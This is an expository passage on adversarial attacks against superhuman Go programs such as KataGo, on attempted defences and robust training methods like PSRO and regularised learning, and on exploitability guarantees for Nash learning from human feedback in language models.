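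This second criticism is stronger, because the passing attack shows that the network alone is highly exploitable under its own training rules, but not that KataGo is exploitable as people normally use it. Without search, KataGo was so weak at passing that even untrained opponents could beat it. A program that placed stones at random around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White. A version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training lost every game to an opponent that played randomly.

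### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues patched KataGo and repeated the attack. The patch forbids KataGo to pass until passing can no longer change the result. The first adversary lost every game against the patched version. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, since it still won about 46% of its games against the original.

The patch also created a new weakness. In some positions, whichever player moves first in a certain area loses stones there. Neither player should move there, but the patched KataGo had to. In a side experiment, one adversary learned to set up such positions and consistently beat the patched version, but lost to the original.

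The main adversary beat both the patched and the original KataGo, so its success did not depend on the patch. The table gives its results against the original. The adversary used only 600 visits a move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

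Ten million visits can take more than an hour a move on a powerful home computer. The final adversary's training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The adversary wins by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones. In the simplified diagram below, K marks KataGo's stones and A the adversary's.

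```
. A A A A A .
A K K K K K A
A K A A A K A
A K A . A K A
A K A A A K A
A K K K K K A
. A A + A A .
```

The sixteen K stones form one connected group with a single liberty (adjacent empty point) left, marked +. If the adversary moves next, it can capture all sixteen by playing there. If KataGo moves next, it can save the ring by playing in the centre, which captures the eight stones inside.

The rings in the actual games were larger and less regular. Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail, in which the patched KataGo had 1,600 visits a move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began a small group that looked doomed, and KataGo surrounded it with a ring of stones. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that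 even someone who had played for a few months might have found, but it played elsewhere and lost it.

KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of a game like this. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture, long after the ring had become impossible to save. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed more gradually.

When an attack fails, the adversary loses by a wide margin, because it gives up most of the board to build the trap. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, shows eight games against KataGo with ten million visits. The adversary won six, by 89.5 to 167.5 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

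### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

Wu's explanation is that KataGo's network counts some liberties more than once. The network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between nearby points on the board. To evaluate a large group, the network has to collect information step by step along the chain of stones. In *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, another LessWrong discussion, Wu suggests that each point in effect passes its neighbours a count of the liberties behind it.

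This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree, where every branch ends. A ring has no end, so the count can go around it repeatedly. In the diagram, the single liberty at + could count as two, then three, making the ring seem safer each time.

A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn such a method. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, cause no trouble because they are common and the network needs only a few layers to recognise them.

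Some evidence supports this account. Wu found that editing a position to break the ring removes the error, even if the stones inside remain surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, one with a complete ring and one without, and found that a few internal signals in the network's 26th layer differed sharply between them. Wu was more than 70% confident that the explanation was broadly right. But the type of network cannot be the whole cause, because the same attack beat a Go program that the researchers later built on a different type, a vision transformer.

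Wu and others had already seen Go programs misjudge such positions. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu recalls testing other networks on them a couple of years earlier and finding the same problem. But nobody had known that an opponent could bring about these rare positions in almost every game.

More search helps KataGo, but only up to a point. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win against an earlier adversary. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The final adversary had trained against much more search. It typically put the ring beyond saving about eight moves before capturing it, compared with about six for the earlier adversary. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost to the final adversary with a million visits a move, it still chose a losing move when given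 a billion visits.

### A triangle that ratings cannot fit

The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it with both colours, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, which is a beginner's level. (Kyu ranks count down as players improve.)

The results are therefore intransitive. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals and so would certainly beat an amateur, and amateurs beat the adversary.

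No set of Elo ratings can reproduce this cycle, because the rating leads around it would have to add up to zero, and all three are positive. Under the Elo formula, the 97.3% win rate alone implies a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.973/0.027), or about 620 points.

The adversary's rating would therefore depend on its opponents. Its games against KataGo would put it more than 1,200 points above the best human, since KataGo at 4,096 visits is more than 600 above, but its games on KGS would put it far below. The researchers estimate that GNU Go, an old program ranked 10 or 11 kyu on KGS, is roughly 2,070 points weaker than the former champion Lee Sedol, and the adversary ranked lower than GNU Go. The two ratings differ by more than 3,000 points. Each rests on a chain of rough comparisons, but errors in them could hardly explain a gap that large.

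Combining all the results would hide the problem. If the three played one another equally often, each would win about half its games, and Elo would rate them almost equal. The same would happen with three rock-paper-scissors players if one always chose rock, one paper and one scissors.

The adversary may have been at a disadvantage against people, because its search still assumed that the opponent would play like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of its human opponents would have helped much, since the adversary also does badly against some older versions of KataGo. The triangle holds either way, because it concerns the adversary as it actually played.

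The result counts against the spinning-top hypothesis of Czarnecki and colleagues if the hypothesis means that very strong programs have no easy counters. KataGo is close to the top in skill, but a player near the bottom beats it.

### Other engines and human players

The researchers next ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. In these games, its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo.

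Those win rates are low, but a beginner would normally have no chance. The researchers point out that someone who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would rank among the world's 250 best players. The adversary's wins came from the same kind of ring.

The adversary did worse against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo than against KataGo, but this does not show that they are much less exploitable. Wu tested both programs on positions with rings and found that they misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. He thinks the adversary did worse mainly because it had learned to lead KataGo in particular into the trap. Another program may choose different moves along the way.

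Adversaries that beat the newest version of KataGo also often lost to a much older and weaker one. After studying the games, a Go expert on the team suspected that the old version also failed to detect the traps. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save its stones.

People turned out to be better than the adversary at adapting the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the attack without a computer's help. The method has four steps:

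1. Build a small group that KataGo will want to surround.
2. Let KataGo's stones close into a ring around it.
3. Surround the ring from outside.
4. Make the capture certain before KataGo starts to defend, while holding enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on KGS at the time, a KataGo program that someone else was running. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move.

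Pelrine then gave the KGS program head starts of three, five and finally nine stones, and still won. Wang and colleagues say that a professional given nine stones would almost never lose to anyone, human or machine. Shin Jin-seo, by comparison, received two stones when he beat KataGo in 2026.

Other players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese program Fine Art. The adversary needed to query a program's network thousands of times during a game to find the weakness. People cannot do this, but they can exploit the weakness after studying some game records.

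### How exploitable KataGo is

Averaged over the two colours, the adversary's 97.3% win rate implies that KataGo at 4,096 visits has an exploitability of at least about 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. At ten million visits, the estimated lower bound is 0.22. That estimate comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be as low as 58%, which gives a conservative lower bound of about 0.08. The results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo give no positive lower bound.

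The lower figure at ten million visits does not mean that search makes KataGo less exploitable in the strict sense, because a better attacker would probably have won more often. The adversary never trained against KataGo with more than 131,072 visits, and its own search assumed that KataGo did not search, which lost it some games. In 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, it lost nine, and in five of those it made a mistake after reaching a winning position. When the researchers had it model KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five, although one of them took 100,000 simulated visits for each of KataGo's replies.

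High exploitability alone is unsurprising. Nobody has worked out perfect play in Go, so every existing program must make mistakes that a perfect opponent could punish. As the previous section explained, a program that always plays the same way scores 0.5 if it can be beaten when it has the winning colour, however rare its mistake is. KataGo could have scored 0.5 because of one obscure 200-move sequence.

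Training the adversary that beat KataGo took a seventh of the computation used to train KataGo and under 2% as many games. The weakness it exploits does not depend on an exact sequence of moves, and a person can learn to use it. Players had studied KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, none had exploited this weakness. Years of public use were therefore poor evidence that no such weakness existed.

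The experiments cannot show how many other weaknesses KataGo has, because training an adversary reinforces the first strategy that wins. The passing trick worked so well against KataGo without search that training put no pressure on the first adversary to find another strategy, and the ring attack appeared only after the patch. The success of the ring attack may keep training from finding other weaknesses in the same way. The experiments also don't settle whether Go programs are unusually vulnerable. Wang and colleagues raise that possibility and suggest attacking strong programs in other games.

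The bounds also apply only to the fixed versions that the researchers attacked. A KataGo that kept learning between games might soon stop losing to this adversary, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new ring attacks have beaten retrained versions too.

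## Attempts to remove the weakness in Go engines

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding ring positions to its training. Later versions learned to beat the original adversary but lost to new adversaries trained against them. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. They trained new adversaries that beat all three, and most of these still won by capturing a ring.

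### Three standards of robustness

Exploitability barely distinguishes one Go program from another. Tseng and colleagues instead use three other standards.

One standard for robustness is that a program should not lose through blunders that a human would avoid. In this test, an all-knowing observer can hand some of the program's moves to a person of ordinary skill. The observer picks the moments but gives no advice. The program fails if the person would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. The improvement must be deliberate because beginners often waste moves capturing stones that are already doomed, which can spoil a trap by accident. Every Go program in the study failed this test. An amateur facing a ring attack could capture the small group inside the ring.

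Another standard is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of games while using no more computation per move than its target. Nobody can try every training method, so a successful attack gives only an upper bound on this amount. Repeating the target's own training would produce an equal player, which would win half its games against the target. An adversary that wins half the time is therefore informative only if it took much less computation to train than the target did, or if it plays badly against everyone else.

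The last standard is how quickly a program improves against an adversary as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly it improves against a copy of itself that has a fixed amount of search. All the defended programs needed more search to beat their strongest adversaries than to beat such a copy.

### Adding ring positions to KataGo's training

KataGo normally starts its training games from an empty board, and rings rarely appear in them. Wu wrote a set of positions based on the original adversary's games and had 0.08% of training games start from them. As online players found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged, he added those, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

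This worked against the original adversary. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 version of KataGo, playing without search, beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games. But Wang and colleagues continued training the adversary against that version, and the adversary then won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move. Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions. The last column of the table includes the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

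| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Same adversary | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Same adversary | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

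Between the December and May versions, Wu added positions from both adversaries that had beaten the December version. Against the May version, the ring adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary, which had previously won 91% of its games, won none of 200. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which made larger, oblong rings and won 75% of its games. A developer who had rerun only the two earlier attacks would have missed this weakness and concluded that the defence worked. The new adversary started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 version and needed only 293 more GPU-days, less than 1% of the computation spent on training KataGo by then.

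The win rates of 75% and 56% mean the May 2024 version's exploitability was at least 0.25 with 4,096 visits and 0.06 with 65,536. The original adversary's 97% win rate against the 2022 version gave a lower bound of 0.47. The added positions may therefore have made KataGo harder to attack, though a better adversary might have won as often against the newer version. The 47% result gives no positive bound, but it is still a failure by the human standard, because amateurs can defend against these attacks almost every time. Kellin Pelrine, who had learned the original attack by hand, also repeated several of the new ones.

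The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could immediately capture one back. The superko rule forbids that recapture because it would recreate an earlier board position. The delay lets the adversary save a group that had looked dead.

Tseng and colleagues found this attack by starting from an early copy of the original adversary that had not yet learned to build rings. In *Beyond the Board*, a forum discussion of the research, Wu reports that KataGo's predictions in these positions do not change when the superko rule changes. The rule almost never matters, and the same shape is usually harmless, so Wu suspects that the network learned to ignore the exception. The mistake shows up within two or three moves, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring.

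### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's defence always lagged behind the latest attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to get ahead by repeating two steps nine times, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo and the original adversary:

1. They froze the adversary and trained KataGo until its win rate levelled off. KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill.
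2. They froze the improved KataGo and trained the adversary against it, until the adversary won most of its games at a set number of visits or the computing budget ran out.

KataGo quickly learned to defend against each new adversary, winning more than 95% of games with 256 visits. It kept beating the earlier adversaries because its training data still included games against them. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries played Go very badly.

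The ninth adversary, which KataGo never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it and the earlier adversaries took 26% as much compute as training KataGo. Like the others, it built a ring, this time around a small diamond of stones. A person who knew how to stop one of the nine attacks could stop them all, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately.

The attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used for the defences, and this limited what KataGo could learn. In rounds five, six and eight, the adversaries never trained against a version of KataGo using more than 32 visits per move, so KataGo trained against weak attacks in the rounds that followed.

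Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries against only the final version of KataGo. One started from the early copy that had not learned to build rings, but it still found a ring attack. It left many of its own stones open to capture, and KataGo lost the ring by filling in its own last liberty instead of capturing those stones. Using 5% as much training compute as KataGo, this adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

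These results suggest that the nine rounds gave KataGo some protection when it searched more. But the ninth adversary had also trained against KataGo at no more than 512 visits, and it still won often at 65,536 visits. A target may also still be vulnerable when an attack stops improving. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that beat KataGo at high visits.

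The defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo beat the final defended version 66% of the time. The defended version was still far stronger than any human.

### Changing the network

Wu suggested that KataGo misjudges rings because its network is convolutional, so most information passes step by step between neighbouring points. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, can compare distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go entirely from its own games, so it could not learn mistakes from a convolutional program. They estimate that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits a move. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

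The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, without any new training. An adversary retrained for 409 more GPU-days won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues had trained the transformer for 563 GPU-days. Including all the earlier training the adversary built on, the attack took more than four times as much compute as training the transformer. The KataGo results are therefore stronger evidence that an attack can succeed with little compute.

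The transformer provides stronger evidence about the cause of the weakness. It became vulnerable early in training, and the problem did not appear to fade as it improved. It also misjudged a ring that the researchers built on an 11×11 board, which suggests that the problem was not simply having too few layers (16) to judge a whole 19×19 board. The retrained adversary also beat a convolutional network that the researchers had trained for comparison, so it was not exploiting something peculiar to transformers. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which suggests that the transformer may be slightly more robust than a convolutional network of equal strength.

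*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found a larger benefit from combining the two designs. Its network, ResTNet, alternates convolutional layers, which pick out local shapes, with transformer layers, which connect the whole board. ResTNet and a purely convolutional network were both trained on the same million games between strong human players. In 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the probability of a successful attack was 70.44% for the convolutional network and 23.91% for ResTNet. ResTNet's mean squared error in recognising rings was also less than half that of the convolutional network.

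Both networks learned from the same games, so the difference probably comes from their design. But the 24 games were played against the original adversary, which had never trained against ResTNet, so they measure resistance to a known attack, as Wu's tests of the old adversaries did. KataGo's win rate against the original adversary also rose sharply, but new adversaries then beat KataGo.

### KataGo's newest networks

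The May 2024 version was not KataGo's strongest at the time. A larger network came out the same month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because that would have required changes to their software. KataGo's training site lists further strong networks from March and April 2026, and KataGo released its first official transformer networks that summer. In its announcement *Transformers are here*, the Go analysis service AI Sensei describes significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

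No published test of a ring attack on any of these 2025 and 2026 networks has been found. The ratings on KataGo's site don't measure resistance to ring attacks, because they come only from games between KataGo networks. The site uses a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but none of them is designed to build rings. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was much weaker than the new ones and had no ring positions added to its training, so the new ones may do better, but only a new attack would show whether they do.

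### Why the weakness persists

The experiments make it unlikely that convolutional networks are the only cause of the weakness, although the ResTNet results suggest that network design affects its severity. Tseng and colleagues think a more likely cause is self-play, in which a program never faces an opponent that plays differently.

Ju and colleagues' results complicate this explanation. Their convolutional network learned only from human games, but it was still vulnerable to most of the attacks in the 24 games. Self-play therefore does not seem necessary for the weakness to arise. Large rings are rare in both human games and self-play, so a network trained on either has few examples to learn from.

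Adding more rings to KataGo's training has not been enough, because there are many kinds of ring and an adversary needs to find only one that KataGo misjudges. In *Beyond the Board*, Wu notes that rings differ in size, in whether the stones inside are safe, in how many liberties each group has, and in whether there is a second ring inside the first. These features can combine in an enormous number of ways, and KataGo does not seem to generalize much from ordinary fights to rings, or from one kind of ring to another.

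Wu gives a similar account in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. He says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". A person can often grasp the idea from a few examples, while a network seems to need examples of most variations. This fits the nine-round experiment, in which nearly a fifth of KataGo's games were against ring-building adversaries and the next variation still beat it.

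### Training against a population

Tseng and colleagues suggest several remedies that they did not test. One is to find ways of training adversaries with less compute, so that KataGo can practise against many more of them. Their own attacks used an average of 568 GPU-days per round. At that rate, a hundred rounds would use about 57,000 GPU-days, well above the roughly 41,500 that KataGo's entire training had used by May 2024. Another remedy is to let KataGo keep learning while an attacker searches for a weakness, so that the attacker has no fixed target.

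They also suggest training methods that keep a population of different policies. One is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and other researchers introduced in 2017. It repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies in the population against one another and record the results.
2. Find an equilibrium mixture of those policies, as if choosing among them were the whole game.
3. Train a new policy to beat that mixture.
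4. Add the new policy to the population.

In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO might start with only "always rock". The best response is "always paper", which joins the population. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of these two is to play only paper, and the best response to that is "always scissors". With all three in the population, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, and no new policy can beat it. Because PSRO keeps the old policies, it avoids the cycling that simple self-play can fall into.

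PSRO also measures exploitability during training, because step 3 trains an attacker against the current mixture. In Go, that attacker would be another trained network, so the result would be only a lower bound on exploitability. PSRO could therefore remove the ring weakness only if step 3 discovered rings, and it would have to discover one kind of ring after another. The nine-round experiment was a simpler version of the same idea, and its main obstacle was the resources needed to find attacks.

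League training, which DeepMind developed for its StarCraft II program AlphaStar, is meant to make these discoveries more likely. It trains the main players alongside exploiters, whose only purpose is to find weaknesses. Some exploiters target the current main players and others target the whole league, and the system periodically restarts them so that they search for new weaknesses. The main players practise against everyone, most often against opponents that beat them. Exploiters do not have to be good all-round players, so a league could in principle produce something like the adversary that beats KataGo but loses to beginners.

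The available evidence on exploitability is not encouraging. In Ding's Street Fighter II experiments, new attackers beat league-trained policies about as often as they beat policies from ordinary self-play. The same was true of policies trained against an equilibrium mixture of earlier versions, much as in PSRO. Those experiments used far less computation than AlphaStar, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test in Go.

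### Regularised learning

Regularised learning deals with cycling by discouraging large changes of policy. The learner pays a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. In a simple version, it plays action a with probability proportional to

ρ(a) × e^(u(a)/η)

where ρ(a) is the reference policy's probability, u(a) is the action's average score against the current opponent, and η is the strength of the penalty.

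If a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper scores 0.25 on average, rock 0 and scissors −0.25. Without a penalty, the learner would switch to always playing paper, then scissors, then rock, and repeat the cycle. With the penalty, a reference policy of one third each and η = 1, it plays paper only 42% of the time. If it then responds to its own new policy in the same way, it plays scissors 36% of the time, and further rounds bring all three moves close to one third.

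The penalty can also make the learner settle on the wrong strategy. If a win with rock counts double, the equilibrium is 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. With the same penalty and reference, the learner settles at about 37% rock, 39% paper and 24% scissors. DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, corrects for this by making the settled policy its new reference and starting again. In this example, the share of paper rises to about 46% in the second round and moves closer to 50% with further rounds.

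In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained a program called DeepNash, using regularised self-play to look for an approximate equilibrium. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, so there are more than 10³³ possible set-ups, and Tseng and colleagues put its game tree at 10¹⁷⁵ times the size of Go's. DeepNash therefore shows that regularised self-play can work in very large games. It reached the level of human experts in tests against them and other programs, which is evidence of strength rather than of low exploitability.

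The evaluation of Ataraxos, a later Stratego program, came closer to a test of exploitability. Its training starts with a strong penalty and large policy changes, then reduces both. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) had it play 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player. They paid him for each win and draw, and told him that the program would not adapt to him, so he had a chance to find a weakness and exploit it. He won one game, drew four and lost 15.

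Niemeijer scored 15% against Ataraxos, counting draws as half a win, so his result puts no positive lower bound on the program's exploitability. But he played only 20 games and, unlike the adversaries that beat KataGo, could not look up the program's probabilities. Sokota and colleagues spent only a few thousand dollars training Ataraxos, so training an adversary against it on a similar budget should be affordable.

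## What theory guarantees in preference games

The penalty that steadied DeepNash's training in Stratego is also standard in training language models to play preference games. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) train a preference model and then look for an equilibrium of the game it defines. Several groups have since proved that related methods approach an equilibrium. Most of their theorems concern the game with the penalty included, and most treat the preference model's probabilities as the true ones. A policy can therefore meet such a guarantee and still lose badly to some answer that people would prefer.

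### The penalised game

In the penalised version of the preference game, each policy also pays for moving away from the reference policy, which is the language model at the start of training. The payment depends on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. KL(π, ref) is the average of log(π(y)/ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π, using natural logarithms. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The payoff is:

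P_τ(π beats π′) = P(π beats π′) − τ × KL(π, ref) + τ × KL(π′, ref)

τ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference gives a certain answer one time in a thousand. A policy that always gives this answer has a KL divergence from the reference of log 1000, or about 6.9. With τ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.069, so the answer has to beat the reference about 57% of the time to offset it.

Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A preference model is often most accurate on responses like the reference policy's, because it trained on those, and a developer may want to stay close to a model already known to be safe. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), Ye, Xiong and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy random, as language models normally are.

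The penalised game is still symmetric and has a value of 1/2. Munos and colleagues prove that it has exactly one equilibrium, even if the preferences contain cycles. A policy's penalised exploitability is the highest penalised payoff any attacker can get against it, minus 1/2. This differs from the exploitability in earlier sections because the penalty also applies to the attacker.

### The penalised best response

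With the penalty, the best response has the same form as the regularised learner's policy in the previous section. It shifts the reference policy's probabilities towards answers that win.

To see why, fix an opponent and write P(y) for the probability that response y beats that opponent. The opponent's own penalty is a constant, so the player only needs to maximise the average of P(y) − τ log(π(y)/ref(y)). Consider this policy:

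b(y) = ref(y) × e^(P(y)/τ) / Z

Z is the average of e^(P(y)/τ) over responses sampled from the reference, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives P(y) = τ log(b(y)/ref(y)) + τ log Z. If we substitute this for P(y), the player's payoff becomes:

τ log Z − τ × KL(π, b)

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if π = b. So b is the best response, and its value is τ log Z, which is τ times the log of an average over reference samples.

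The penalised best response can depend heavily on the reference. In the lopsided cycle from the first section, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 80%. Suppose the opponent always answers A and τ = 0.1. If the reference gives the three answers equally often, the penalised best response answers C about 95% of the time. If the reference gives C only once in a million and splits the rest between A and B, the best response answers C about 0.004% of the time and mostly answers A.

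The penalised exploitability of a policy π follows from the same formula. With Z calculated against π, it is:

τ log Z + τ × KL(π, ref) − 1/2

In the example, "always A" has a penalised exploitability of 0.31 with the even reference and 0.013 with the reference that rarely answers C. Its ordinary exploitability is 0.3 in both cases. A policy can therefore look nearly unexploitable in the penalised game just because the reference seldom produces the answer that beats it.

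Anyone who can sample from the reference and query the preference model can estimate Z, but in practice the estimate is likely to be too low. With τ = 0.01, the terms in the average range from 1 to e¹⁰⁰, so a few rare, strong responses can account for nearly all of the average, and a thousand samples will probably miss them.

### How exploitable a penalised equilibrium can be

At the penalised equilibrium π*, no attacker π′ scores more than 1/2. Moving the penalties to the other side gives a limit on its actual win rate:

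P(π′ beats π*) ≤ 1/2 + τ × [KL(π′, ref) − KL(π*, ref)]

This limit is useful against attackers that stay near the reference. For example, an attacker could sample 64 responses from the reference and submit the one with the highest score. Ye and colleagues note that picking the best of n responses gives a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.2 for n = 64. With τ = 0.01, this attacker wins at most 53.2% of the time.

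An attacker that always gives one particular response y has a KL divergence of −log ref(y), so the limit becomes:

P(y beats π*) ≤ 1/2 + τ × [−log ref(y) − KL(π*, ref)]

With τ = 0.01 and ref(y) = e⁻⁵⁰, the right-hand side is 1 minus 0.01 times the equilibrium's KL divergence from the reference. If the equilibrium stays close to the reference, the limit is nearly 1 and rules out almost nothing. Probabilities as small as e⁻⁵⁰ are common for long texts. A response of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), each 60% likely, has a probability of about e⁻⁵¹.

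The equilibrium can be this weak. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, R and S, and R always beats S. Against any mixture of the two, R's win rate is 50 percentage points higher than S's, so the equilibrium multiplies the reference's odds of R by e^(0.5/0.01), or e⁵⁰. If the reference gives R with probability e⁻⁵⁰, the equilibrium gives R and S equally often, and R beats it 75% of the time. If that probability is e⁻⁶⁰ instead, the equilibrium almost never gives R, and R beats it more than 99.99% of the time. Its exploitability is nearly 0.5, the maximum, although its penalised exploitability is exactly zero.

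The probability of an exact wording can overstate the problem, because many wordings may express the same idea and an attacker can use all of them in the reference's own proportions. The attacker's KL divergence from the reference is then −log q, where q is the total probability the reference gives to that kind of answer. If one in a million of the reference's answers is of this kind, the attacker wins at most 64% of the time with τ = 0.01. The guarantee fails for kinds of answer that the reference hardly ever gives in any wording.

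A smaller τ tightens the limit but also lets the policy move further from the responses on which the preference model is reliable. Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 in their main experiments.

### How the methods learn

Munos and colleagues call their algorithm Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, a method that improves a policy in steps while limiting how far each step moves. Each round has three steps:

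1. Mix the current policy with the reference by multiplying π(y)^(1−ητ) by ref(y)^(ητ) and rescaling. Here η is the step size.
2. Find the probability P(y) that each response beats this mixture.
3. Multiply the mixture's probability of each response by e^(η × P(y)) and rescale. The result is the next policy.

In the lopsided cycle, suppose the reference is even, τ = 0.1 and η = 1. The first mixture is also even, and C has the highest win rate against it. After one round, the policy gives C 35.6% of the time and A and B 32.2% each. After the second round, C has risen to 37.7% and B has moved ahead of A, because B beats C. With steps that shrink over time, the policy approaches the penalised equilibrium, about 20% A, 37% B and 44% C. That equilibrium is slightly exploitable in the original game, where C beats it 52% of the time.

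The other methods use nearly the same update but change the opponent. In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO), Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compare each response with responses from the current policy instead of the mixture. This is easier with a language model because computing the mixture would require rescaling the probabilities of every possible response. To avoid this, Munos and colleagues mix the two models' probabilities one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different policy.

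INPO also avoids estimating a win rate for every response, which would take many comparisons. It draws pairs of responses from the current policy, obtains a preference judgment for each pair, and trains the model to raise the log-probability of the winner relative to the loser by a fixed amount, after adjusting for the pull toward the reference policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that, averaged over enough pairs, this training objective has the same solution as the exact update.

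*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) updates the policy twice in each round. It first calculates a provisional policy from win rates against the current one, then returns to the current policy and updates it using win rates against the provisional one. The policy thus responds to its opponent's likely next policy, which reduces the circling that cyclic preferences cause.

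*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) keeps simple self-play but adds a second penalty, for moving away from a saved copy of the policy. Each stage of training approximately solves the game with both penalties and saves the result as the new copy. The second penalty keeps each stage stable. DeepNash also changes its reference between stages, but this method keeps the penalty for moving away from the original reference, so it still aims at the original penalised equilibrium.

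### What the theorems bound

The table lists the main results. T is the number of updates, and the rates leave out constants and logarithms. "Distance" means the KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium to the learned policy.

| Method | What the theorem bounds | For which policy | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Distance | The last | 1/T |
| INPO | Penalised duality gap | The average of all | 1/√T |
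| INPO | Distance | The last | 1/T |
| EGPO | Penalised duality gap | The last | (1 − ητ)^T |
| EGPO, uniform reference | Ordinary duality gap | The last | 1/T |
| Proximal point, no prompts | Penalised exploitability | The last | 1/T |
| Proximal point, many prompts | Penalised exploitability | The last | 1/√T |

These theorems don't require consistent preferences, only that P(y beats y′) and P(y′ beats y) add up to one. The attacker can be any policy, though Zhang and colleagues consider only policies that can produce the same responses as the reference. In the penalised results, every attacker's score is reduced according to its distance from the reference, so a rare winning response counts for little.

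A guarantee for the last policy is more practical than one for the average, because using the average would mean storing every version of the model and picking one at random for each response. According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), existing algorithms either have a guarantee only for the average or add a penalty for moving away from the previous policy to get a guarantee for the last one.

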